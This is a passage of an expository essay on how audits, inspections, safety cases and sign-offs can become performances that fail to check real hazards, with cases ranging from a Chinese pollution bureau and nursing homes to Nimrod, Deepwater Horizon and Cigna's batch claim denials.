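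To supply the missing mechanism, Power proposes a model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets a checker trace a reported figure back to its source. Staff first produce what he calls primary traces, which are simplified, standard entries such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. The organisation then adds these up into an account of its performance, which outsiders may reduce to a rating or a rank. In Power's model, repeating these steps changes the people who carry them out.

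British universities have to report the social and economic impact of their research. A lecturer who thinks the measure is crude still has to save letters from charities and records of meetings with officials, and after a few years may start to plan projects with that evidence in mind. The department may appoint somebody to collect it. Staff still complain about the impact score, but they also discuss it as a fact about the department. Power calls this taken-for-granted quality "facticity", and a figure can have it without being accurate. Resistance can strengthen the process, since a critic who disputes a ranking has to study the figures behind it and may end up asking for better ones.

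Similarly, an inspectorate that has filed reports for twenty years has templates, databases and staff who know how to fill them. It can keep using these even if its reports never lead to a remedy. The model could therefore explain why reports outlast the power to correct problems, but not why that power would disappear.

Power thinks audit trails can do good as well as harm, because they can make a neglected value visible enough for people to act on it. He takes one example from Anthony Hopwood, another accounting scholar, who observed that the cost of patient care was only an idea promoted by health economists until accounting made it something hospitals could work with. Seafood companies also use audit trails to show where a catch came from. Power therefore treats the familiar damage as one side of a trade-off between the risks and benefits of accounting for a value. His model is theoretical,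 so it doesn't show how often the benefits outweigh the risks.

### A pollution bureau that could not close factories

The political scientist Iza Ding studied officials who knew they could not do what the public wanted. In *Performative Governance*, Ding (2020) defines the term as the theatrical use of language, symbols and gestures to give citizens an impression of good governance. She sorts state behaviour by capacity and scrutiny. Capacity covers money, staff and expertise, and the political authority to use them. Scrutiny is public pressure on officials to act.

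| | Low public scrutiny | High public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | Inert: officials do little | Performative: officials display concern and effort |
| **High capacity** | Paternalistic: officials use their power for good or ill | Substantive: officials deliver results |

Ding began five months of fieldwork in 2013 at the environmental protection bureau of a developed coastal city that she calls Lakeville. She told The China Project in an interview, *The performative state of China’s environmental governance*, that she had chosen it as her example of good environmental governance. The staff had advanced degrees in science, engineering and law, and carried tablets that sent inspection data to a central database. She climbed smokestacks with them and followed them into sewage ditches. Some factories were plainly breaking the rules, but the bureau could not legally close a factory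 or impose a large fine because the municipal government and higher levels reserved those powers.

The officials still worked hard. According to Gordon's (2023) review of Ding's book, also titled *The Performative State*, they dealt with hundreds of complaints a day and sometimes inspected factories in the middle of the night, but the factories hardly changed and were rarely even fined. Mark Blyth, the host of The Rhodes Center Podcast, cited the book's figure that 75% of working hours went on answering complaints (*State power in China*, 2023). Officials served tea to visitors and listened to callers for as long as they wanted to talk, with orders not to hang up. One caller was angry about the smell of a neighbour's cooking, and another, who reported a paper plant, turned out to represent the one next door. Some wanted to talk about their marriages. One of the staff described the job to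 Ding as "face work".

Their incentives made this a sensible use of time. Officials could be fired for seeming unresponsive, and Ding mentions a more recent rule in Beijing under which two citizen complaints could cost an official a large part of the annual bonus. These penalties applied to an official's manner, which officials could control, while air quality depended on decisions made elsewhere. Ambitious staff could also leave. An official whom Ding calls Max tried for three years to pass an internal exam and then moved to a stronger agency, so the bureau lost one of the people best placed to press for more authority.

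#### How strong the evidence is

From outside, a performance of governance can look exactly like actual governance. Owen (2023), in another review titled *The Performative State*, notes that Ding needed several months inside the bureau before she concluded that its intensive monitoring had very little tangible effect on air quality. This is a good argument for fieldwork, but it also means the central finding depends on one observer in one bureau.

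The history of China's environmental agencies gives the grid some further support. In the 1990s, when few people complained about pollution, observers described local officials reading newspapers and following the stock market. Public anger rose around the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the agencies remained weak. They gained authority after a government reorganisation in 2018, and Ding began to see more substantive work, though she still called it sporadic in 2022. The agencies moved from the inert cell to the performative cell and then towards the substantive cell, as the grid would suggest. But the central government's priorities also changed over this period, so the sequence cannot show how much public scrutiny contributed.

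Pollution measurements offer a separate check. In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2019) compared sulphur dioxide near Chinese coal power plants with the dates on which the central government sent inspectors to each city. Concentrations fell by 25–27% on average during the inspections and returned to their earlier levels afterwards. Evidently the plants could pollute less when somebody with enough authority was watching. How long the reductions lasted depended on whether a plant answered to central or local regulators. Letting citizens file complaints during a crackdown did not make it more effective in the long run, which fits Ding's view that public pressure achieves little without lasting authority behind it. The comparison with Lakeville is only indirect, however, because power plants differ from its small factories.

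Ding's surveys suggest that the performance had some effect on its audience. Owen reports that online coverage of the performance was associated with somewhat higher approval of the local environmental agency. People who were more satisfied with local environmental governance were also more likely to file complaints and less likely to join protests. Ding reads this as a sign that the complaints system kept people with grievances from protesting. It could also mean that people who already trusted the government preferred its official channels.

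The display can fail when contrary information gets out. In Flint, Michigan, politicians drank tap water on television after a whistleblower and a Virginia Tech report exposed the city's contaminated supply, and many residents were not persuaded. Ding did not study such cases through fieldwork, and Owen doubts whether they show performative governance in the same sense as Lakeville.

Officials may sometimes perform for their superiors rather than the public. Ding cited an argument by Zhuoran Li, a doctoral student, that low-level officials during China's Covid lockdowns performed mainly for their superiors and cared much less about what citizens wanted. The two audiences are hard to separate in Lakeville, because superiors could fire an official for upsetting a citizen.

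### Lenders, donors and legislatures

Some audiences reward displays of compliance with money. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations with prestigious structures find it easier to obtain loans and donations, and later scholars found the same pattern among states.

The political scientist Andrew Walter used the term "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. International lenders and Western governments wanted Asian states to adopt international standards for banking supervision, accounting and corporate governance. Governments would have frightened investors by openly refusing and hurt powerful domestic firms by fully complying. They therefore had reason to adopt the rules but apply them loosely, especially where outsiders could not easily check. For instance, a supervisor could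 copy the international rule on how much capital a bank must hold, then let a weak bank record its bad loans as good ones.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that a weak state can gain support in a related way, by copying the laws and agencies of a strong one. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", after the way a harmless snake may gain protection by having the colours of a venomous one. An aid donor can see within a year whether a government has set up an anti-corruption commission, but might wait a decade to learn whether corruption fell. If the donor pays for the commission, the government has reason to set one up and less reason to attempt the slower work of reducing corruption. When this happens repeatedly, the state can end up with more agencies but no more ability to run them.

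In mock compliance, the government prefers not to enforce the rule, whereas mimicry can occur even when officials sincerely want the new agency to work. Lenders may be acting reasonably in either case. A loan officer who must decide this year needs something observable, and a new supervisory law is at least weak evidence that the government intends to enforce it. That evidence becomes weaker once every borrower knows that passing such a law is enough to satisfy lenders.

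A legislature can create the same demand by statute. A duty to report every six months does not lapse when a body loses its members or powers, unless the law provides for that. The US privacy board meets such a duty with unusual candor by notifying Congress that it has no quorum.

Budgets can also reward inspectorates for producing reports rather than correcting violations. Suppose an inspectorate has 1,000 working days a year. An inspection with a report takes two days, and pursuing a violation until the firm fixes it takes another 20. If the inspectors pursue no violations, they can produce 500 reports. If they pursue 25, those cases take 500 days and leave time for only 250 reports. A finance ministry that pays by the report would give the inspectorate twice as much money in the first case, even though it got no violations fixed. Inspectors who notice that reports fund next year's posts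 have a reason to keep producing them, even if they don't want to deceive anyone.

### The risk of cancelling a check

Officials may also keep an empty procedure because they fear being blamed if they cancel it. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the public administration scholar Christopher Hood described how officials protect themselves from blame. They can manage how events are presented, hand a risky task to somebody else, or follow a set procedure so closely that nobody can fault their judgement. Routine reports help with the last of these. Ding described blame avoidance as closely related to performative governance.

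A small calculation shows why the usefulness of a check may hardly affect the decision to keep it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, and suppose that the check is empty, so that *p* is the same with or without it. An official who cancelled the check will suffer more blame after a disaster than one who kept it. The official gains personally from keeping it when

*p* × (extra blame for having cancelled) > personal cost of keeping it

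Suppose the chance is 2% and the extra blame would cost the official $50,000 in lost pay. The expected loss from cancelling is $1,000 a year. The official has reason to keep the check if it takes less than $1,000 worth of their own time and trouble a year, even if the agency spends $500,000 a year on it. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry does not depend on them, because the agency pays for the check while the official bears the blame for ending it.

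People would have less reason to sign an empty report if doing so carried its own penalty. An engineer who can lose a licence for certifying a bridge without inspecting it, for example, has a reason to refuse. Blame avoidance therefore predicts empty reports mainly where people expect that saying they followed the procedure will protect them.

### Which explanations compete

The officials Ding described lacked the authority to enforce the rules, while the governments Walter described often had the authority but did not use it. Giving officials new powers could distinguish the two explanations, since fines should follow if they had been unable to enforce the rules but not if they had been unwilling. Both problems may have been present in Lakeville, at different levels of government. The bureau could not close a factory, and the city government could but usually did not, so a study of the bureau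 alone would find only the lack of authority.

Meyer and Rowan also differ from Power over whether outsiders inspect organisations. In their account, organisations survive because outsiders trust them without inspecting them, while in Power's, organisations produce ever more evidence about themselves. The accounts can be reconciled where the evidence concerns things that never affect the core work. They still conflict where checking reorganises that work, as it did in the law schools, because staff there could not carry on as before behind a façade.

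The reasons also differ in whether they depend on people believing that the reports change anything. Comfort for investors, support from donors and Ding's effect on public approval all weaken if people learn that the reports change nothing. Legal duty and fear of blame do not weaken in this way. A leak might end a politician's public display of drinking the water, but neither a leak nor a critical newspaper story that everyone in the agency had read would end a report required by statute.

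Most of the other mechanisms can operate together. A legislature may require a report by statute, and staff then develop templates and habits that make the next one easy to produce. A donor may come to expect the report, and an official who proposes dropping it then has to answer to the donor and to anyone looking for someone to blame after the next accident. Repealing the statute would remove only one of these reasons to keep producing the report.

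None of these explanations fits Robbins very well. He had no audience, and his agency's budget did not depend on how many files he boxed. He was working for his successors, which can be reasonable, because a body that has kept its staff, records and routines may recover faster than one that has to start again. The Swiss and Swedish officers in Korea could defend their weekly meetings the same way, though the defence is weaker after so many years.

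## Checking documents instead of the hazard

An oversight body can keep its members, access and remedies and still correct very little if its inspectors check the records of a hazard instead of the hazard itself. For example, nursing-home residents who cannot move themselves develop pressure sores unless somebody turns them every couple of hours. Inspectors cannot watch a bed day and night, so regulators expect homes to keep a turning schedule and chart each turn, and inspectors read the charts. Staff learn that they get in trouble for a blank box but that a missed turn usually leaves no trace, so some fill in the boxes at the end of the shift.

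Braithwaite and colleagues cite a 2003 American study that compared the charts with what happened. Staff had recorded turning 95% of the residents at risk of sores every two hours, but observers found that 78% were not moved even every three hours. If both percentages refer to the same residents, the charts were wrong for at least 73% of them.

Checks in other fields move from the hazard to the record in much the same way. Nobody can watch the hazard directly because it is hidden, rare or continuous, so the regulator requires a management system with procedures, named people in charge and records. An auditor tests whether the system has produced those records, a habit Power described in his work on auditing. Staff who know what the auditor will ask write the records to answer those questions. Each step has a decent reason, and the records can lose their value without anyone lying, because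 staff may truthfully record only what the auditor wants to know.

How much a passed check is worth depends on how often a dangerous system would also have passed:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / P(pass)

Suppose that 70% of wards turn their residents properly, and that an observer passes 95% of the good wards and 20% of the bad ones after watching them. A pass then raises the probability that a ward is good from 70% to about 92%. If an auditor reads the charts instead, and 95% of both good and bad wards have complete charts, a pass leaves the probability at 70%. An official who became 92% confident after reading the charts would have false assurance, meaning confidence based on a check that good and bad wards are equally likely to pass.

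### Probative blindness

*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls this problem probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. For the term to apply, someone must have carried out a specific activity at a particular time, the people involved must have intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the beliefs of those who make decisions about the system must not have changed as a result. The term describes a single performance of an activity, so the same technique can be informative in one firm and blind in another.

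The definition of a blind check excludes tests that nobody ran and safety posters, which nobody expected to discover anything. It also excludes cases where a check works but managers do nothing about the danger it reveals.

However, a sound test of a safe system also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, so the definition works best where a real problem is known to have existed. Rae and Alexander therefore searched the official reports on four disasters or near-disasters for checks that should have revealed the cause.

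In 2006, the maker of the Boeing 787's batteries drove a steel nail through a cell to short-circuit it. It concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. The firm that designed the electrical subsystem built its risk calculations on that result, Boeing reviewed the calculations, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis. None of the reviewers caught the weak assumption. Two batteries failed in January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, when short circuits spread from cell to cell. The battery maker had also scanned every battery for defects, but at a resolution too coarse to show them.

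In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to test whether the cement had sealed the well. The pressure should have stayed low, but it rose. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of, repeated the test on a different pipe and accepted the better result. The well blew out the same day, killing 11 people.

NASA staff did several reviews of the foam that kept breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. One report estimated a 99% chance of losing no foam from the area in question. Its calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam's condition as flights with no loss. Accident investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing the piece that hit Columbia.

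In one of the four cases, the Australian government's home insulation programme of 2009, officials knew less after their risk assessment than before it. Industry representatives told them in February about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials held workshops and hired risk consultants, but the risk register they completed in April omitted training and workplace safety. Rae and Alexander suggest calling this loss of knowledge "retrograde probative amnesia." Four installers died on the programme, two of them electrocuted while stapling foil.

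Rae and Alexander sort the ways a check can fail to reveal a danger into four groups. The analysts may make a mistake, as with the nail test, or may find a problem but dismiss it as a fault in the test, as on the rig. Managers may examine bad news more strictly than good news. Shuttle managers, for instance, required engineers to prove that the damage was dangerous rather than that it was safe. Finally, somebody summarising the work for a superior may leave out an analyst's doubts. Rae and Alexander also suggest seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

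| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Strong prior belief in safety | The battery maker had over 14,000 similar cells in service and had never seen one overheat uncontrollably |
| Concern shifts from safety to compliance | The Australian minister did not ask how large the remaining risks were |
| Success means finding no problem | Boeing's battery analysis served to demonstrate that the design met numerical targets |
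| Strong desire for certainty | Shuttle managers focused on the answer and passed over its uncertainty |
| Too little skill or capacity | The engineer who modelled Columbia's damage had used the software only twice before |
| Separation from design or operations | No electricians attended the main consultation on insulation |
| Problems are hard to act on | Australian officials treated the programme's start date as fixed |

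Rae and Alexander present these conditions as hypotheses. They had no comparison group of projects that ended safely, and they took the causal claims in the accident reports at face value. They also write that the conditions exist in many, if not most, organisations that run dangerous systems. A manager can therefore use the list as a reason to distrust reassuring results in general, but not to identify which result is wrong.

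### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force had flown the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, for decades. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) presents the findings of an independent inquiry into the loss, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave.

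The aircraft had a recent safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Producing it took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review reprinted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Three organisations were formally responsible for the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over its work. Hazard H73, the danger of fire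 around the hot pipe, was in both groups, so the two figures overlap and do not add up to 70%.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon." Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, and quotes the review's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable.

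The hazard had been on the list for years before the fire, but nobody had assessed it properly, and the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression beside fuel and hot metal. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew the aircraft best, but they took no part in preparing the safety case and very few had heard of it. Those who did take part believed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. Rae and Alexander note that these participants expected the exercise to document that confidence.

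Unlike a forged chart, the paperwork in this case contained evidence that the work was incomplete. A careful reader could have counted the open hazards and refused to sign, even without visiting the aircraft.

The review concluded that proper work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That reply addresses how the fire started, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism of the safety case, because fuel close to a hot pipe needed a proper assessment whether or not it ever caught fire.

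Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". They argued that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be, and auditors examined how they had compiled the safety case more than what it contained. A former railway inspector had earlier told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground.

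### Fantasy documents and the Gulf of Mexico

Some hazards, unlike a Nimrod aircraft, cannot be inspected in advance. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for events that planners had hardly any experience of, such as a huge oil spill, a nuclear war or the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident. Clarke called these plans "fantasy documents". Their writers make the unfamiliar event look manageable by treating it as a larger version of something familiar. For example, they use experience with small spills in calm water as evidence that a company can clean up an enormous one at sea. The plans help to persuade regulators and the public that the organisation has the danger under control, and their writers may believe this too.

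The Deepwater Horizon blowout exposed several such plans. US regulators had approved plans by BP and its competitors for responding to a spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In June 2010 a House subcommittee compared the plans of five oil companies, and its chairman, Ed Markey, said they were 90% identical. The same contractor had prepared all five. Four mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three gave a telephone number for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. The regulator could have found the last error by calling the number, but not by merely confirming that the plan included a list of contacts.

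The plan's figures for recovering oil mattered more than its reference to walruses. BP listed equipment able to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The well released at most roughly 60,000 barrels a day, so on paper BP had about eight times the capacity it needed. Skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil. The regulations let companies calculate a skimmer's capacity as a fixed fraction of its manufacturer's claimed throughput, so an official who checked BP's arithmetic would have found it correct. The calculation did not account for how much oil a skimmer could reach once the oil had spread thinly over a large area of sea.

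### Ritualism in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a better place to test paperwork than oil spills, because researchers can compare the records with daily care. Braithwaite and colleagues list ten types of ritualism, including documentation ritualism, in which a home keeps proper records but gives poor care.

An American research team checked the records of physical restraints, which staff were supposed to untie every two hours so that the resident could move. The team put an invisible fluorescent mark on each knot and later used a special light to see whether anybody had untied it. In most cases the staff had recorded a release that never happened. Another team studied 779 residents in 30 American nursing homes and asked the ones who could give reliable answers how often staff helped them to the toilet. Residents whose records showed a regular toileting schedule reported no more help than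 residents without one.

Besides falsifying records, some homes kept care plans mainly to show inspectors. In a Chicago home, a nurse admitted to inspectors that the care staff had no access to the residents' care plans, which existed "to show the state surveyors". The inspectors said many homes kept such records away from care assistants because the assistants might write something that got the home into trouble. An Australian home wrote care plans for 105 residents between a state inspection on a Friday and a federal one expected on Monday.

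Most of these examples come from the United States and Australia. Braithwaite and colleagues saw English inspectors under the same pressure to supply reassuring reports, though less than in America. English inspectors had more freedom to follow up a problem a resident mentioned, while American inspectors divided the forms among themselves and seldom read one another's.

When New York tested new inspection protocols in the 1980s, evaluators treated one inspector's direct observation as a mistake. They wanted to know why pairs of inspectors disagreed. The protocol told inspectors to judge from the chart whether a resident's pressure sore was improving, but one inspector watched the staff give care and saw that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the disagreement to that inspector "doing more than he/she was instructed to do".

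### The reliability paradox

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) argued that detailed rules made nursing home inspectors less consistent, although lawmakers usually write such rules in the hope of making inspectors more consistent. Australia introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including one that asked for a "homelike environment". The United States had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and with state rules added, most inspectors had to check over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that the Australian standards embarrassed them at first and that they assumed no two inspectors would agree on them.

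Researchers tested the reliability of the ratings by sending an experienced nurse into 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the government's inspection team. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards until each had rated the home. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.93 before they compared notes and 0.96 afterwards. They gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes before the discussion and 94% after it.

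The American results were much worse. In a Wisconsin study, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart. They cited 437 deficiencies between them but agreed on only 8%. In Tennessee, two teams visited 21 homes with a day between visits. The second team cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited, although it found twice as many deficiencies overall. A study in New York and Massachusetts found better agreement, with the teams agreeing on 58% of the deficiencies, but it covered only 13 homes.

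These percentages are not directly comparable, because the Australian figures count every rating, including those where both sides found the standard met, while the American ones count only deficiencies. The Wisconsin result can be roughly converted by assuming that both teams applied 500 rules in each of the 20 homes, which makes 10,000 ratings. They disagreed on about 402 of these, so they agreed on 96%, a higher rate than Australia's. But nearly all of that agreement would arise by chance, because both teams passed almost everything. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is about 0.13 for Wisconsin, against 0.77 to 0.89 for the Australian standard on homelike environments. The paradox remains after the conversion, although the month between the Wisconsin visits may account for some of the disagreement.

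Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the difference between Australian and American nursing home inspections to how much inspectors can keep in mind. An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards together, list the evidence for and against each one, and return for more if something was missing. American inspectors couldn't do this with a thousand rules. They noted the problems they had seen, looked for a rule to cite for each, and ticked "met" for the rest without reading them. Their choice of rule depended on habit, profession and how severe they wanted to be. One Chicago team passed a home on every dietary rule because its food problems looked too serious to check in the time available. A dietician came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same rules.

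The broad standards also led inspectors to consult the residents. Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether a home's residents like the food. The temperature of the food as it leaves the kitchen is more objective, but management can record it perfectly for the day of the inspection.

Inspectors can give consistent ratings that are wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that Australian inspectors may have agreed partly because they only did "shallow digging". American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the Australian visits missed. The samples in both countries were small, and the Braithwaites suspected that ratings differed between Australian states. In addition, 93% of Australia's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, so a regulator that copied the 31 standards without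 the training and discussion might not get the same result.

### When judges accept the procedure

A judge in a discrimination case faces a problem like the inspector's, because nobody can observe why a manager passed over a candidate. But the employer can produce an equal-opportunity policy and a grievance procedure. In a 2011 study, the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see how judges treated such evidence.

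Edelman and colleagues distinguished three stages in how judges treat an employer's grievance procedure. In the first, the judge merely mentions the procedure when describing the employer. In the second, the judge treats it as relevant to whether discrimination took place. In the third, which they call deference, the judge infers from the procedure's existence that the employer treated people fairly, without asking whether the procedure works.

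Deference became more common over the 35 years. It was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required judges to assess the organisation without direct evidence of a discriminatory act. Even if employers' procedures improved during that time, this would not justify deference as the study defines it, because a judge who never asked how a procedure worked could not know that it had improved.

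The Supreme Court moved partly in the same direction. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that a grievance procedure did not automatically protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment. Two decisions in 1998, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, then gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. A judge who applies this test loosely may accept an employee handbook as evidence of reasonable care without checking what happened to earlier complaints, as a stricter judge would.

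Some procedures do change employers' behavior. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, compared 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people responsible for diversity was followed by the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did little. A court that gives an employer equal credit for either kind of measure ignores this difference in results.

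### Are documents the only practical check?

Regulators have good reasons for relying on documents. Nobody can watch an aircraft long enough to see a failure that occurs once in ten million flights, so somebody has to reason about it and write the reasoning down. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* also gives a historical reason. Until 1974, British workplace safety depended largely on specific rules that regulators wrote after accidents, and those rules could not keep up with new technology. The law then set general goals and left the methods to employers. After a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, killing 167 people, offshore operators had to produce safety cases. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the fire, thought a safety case should be how an operator demonstrates to itself that its work is safe.

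Haddon-Cave accepted this argument even after the Nimrod inquiry and called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. Rae and Alexander thought the new name would cause confusion but agreed that an exercise meant to find danger will be conducted differently from one meant to demonstrate safety.

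Better instructions for writing documents have not solved the problem. The Military Aviation Authority, set up after the Nimrod inquiry, reports in its manual that safety cases are "all too often" just a store of evidence with no coherent argument. Such safety cases fall short of what Haddon-Cave asked for, though they may not be as poor as the Nimrod's.

The arguments for checking documents are sound, but they don't justify checking only documents. An inspector can use the records to decide where to look, then compare a few of them with the ward, the aircraft or the well. If 10% of the entries in a care home's records of turning residents are false, an inspector who independently tests 30 random entries has a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. Such tests can require little equipment, and the researchers who marked the knots needed only a fluorescent pen and a lamp.

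When the feared event is too rare to observe, a regulator can still test the assumptions behind the document. The battery maker could have repeated the nail test on the finished battery at its highest operating temperature. A drill at sea could have measured how much oil a skimmer recovers. If a plan can't be tested this way either, the regulator can refuse to treat it as evidence. In 1983, Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that no plan could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant and declined to take part in one, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

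## Approvals by people who cannot realistically refuse

Suffolk County could reject an evacuation plan it did not believe in, but many people whose approval a procedure requires can refuse only in theory. An insurer's doctor may have seconds to review each claim, and an engineer may have to sign off on code that nobody on the team has read. Their signatures still take effect, so the patient gets the bill and the code goes into use. But those signatures do not show that the signer would have stopped a bad case.

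### What a real approval needs

To refuse bad cases, an approver needs enough time to examine each one, enough knowledge to recognise a fault, the authority to stop a faulty case, and a job they will keep if they refuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue similarly that people who oversee an AI system need both the understanding to see when to step in and the control to do so. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should train on cases known to be wrong and that, where employers measure output, overruling the machine should not damage reviewers' careers.

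None of these conditions makes up for the lack of another. The pollution officials in Lakeville knew which factories were breaking the rules but could not close them. A doctor who may overrule a computer but never sees the patient's file has no basis for doing so. Even a reviewer with time, knowledge and authority may still sign if every refusal lowers a score that affects her pay.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

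Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. A system called PxDx checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. Claims that did not match went in batches to a company doctor, who rejected them with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to company documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

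One Cigna medical director signed 121,000 PxDx denials in January and February 2022, about 25 times as many cases as a reviewer could check in that time at four minutes each. Cigna's spreadsheets listed four minutes at the time for a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). At that rate, a reviewer can check 120 cases in an eight-hour day, or 4,800 in the roughly 40 working days of those two months.

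Most PxDx claims were for tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, so four minutes may be longer than necessary to review each one. But the director's denials took about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and even at 30 seconds each they would have taken about 1,000 hours, while two months of full-time work is about 320 hours.

Cigna's savings depended on that speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and decided by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Individual reviews would have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if Cigna denied the claims without anyone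 reading the files.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle." A good list applied consistently might indeed make fewer mistakes than a tired doctor, but then patients depend on the quality of the list, which can't be judged from a doctor's signature. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a PxDx denial for a $350 blood test that had correctly detected a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most errors in the list would never have reached such a reviewer.

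Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients brought a class action, and in its reply Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

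### The cost of slowing down

Debby Day reviewed prior authorisation requests at Cigna, and for these she did see the patients' files. She had nearly 15 years' experience and the authority to approve or refuse. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she found serious errors in the summaries nurses prepared for her. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck for a patient whose injury was in the hip. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, which Day said would certainly have led to a denial.

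Finding such errors took time, and Cigna sent its doctors a monthly table comparing their output. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a productivity score of at least 70%, and it warned her that she could lose her job. The company would not say how it calculated the score. Rucker and Armstrong reproduced the 2022 scores of 87% of the listed doctors by multiplying the number of cases each doctor handled by the minutes allotted per case, then dividing by the hours worked. By that formula, a doctor who handled only four-minute cases would score 70% if she averaged about 5.7 minutes per case and 50% if she averaged eight.

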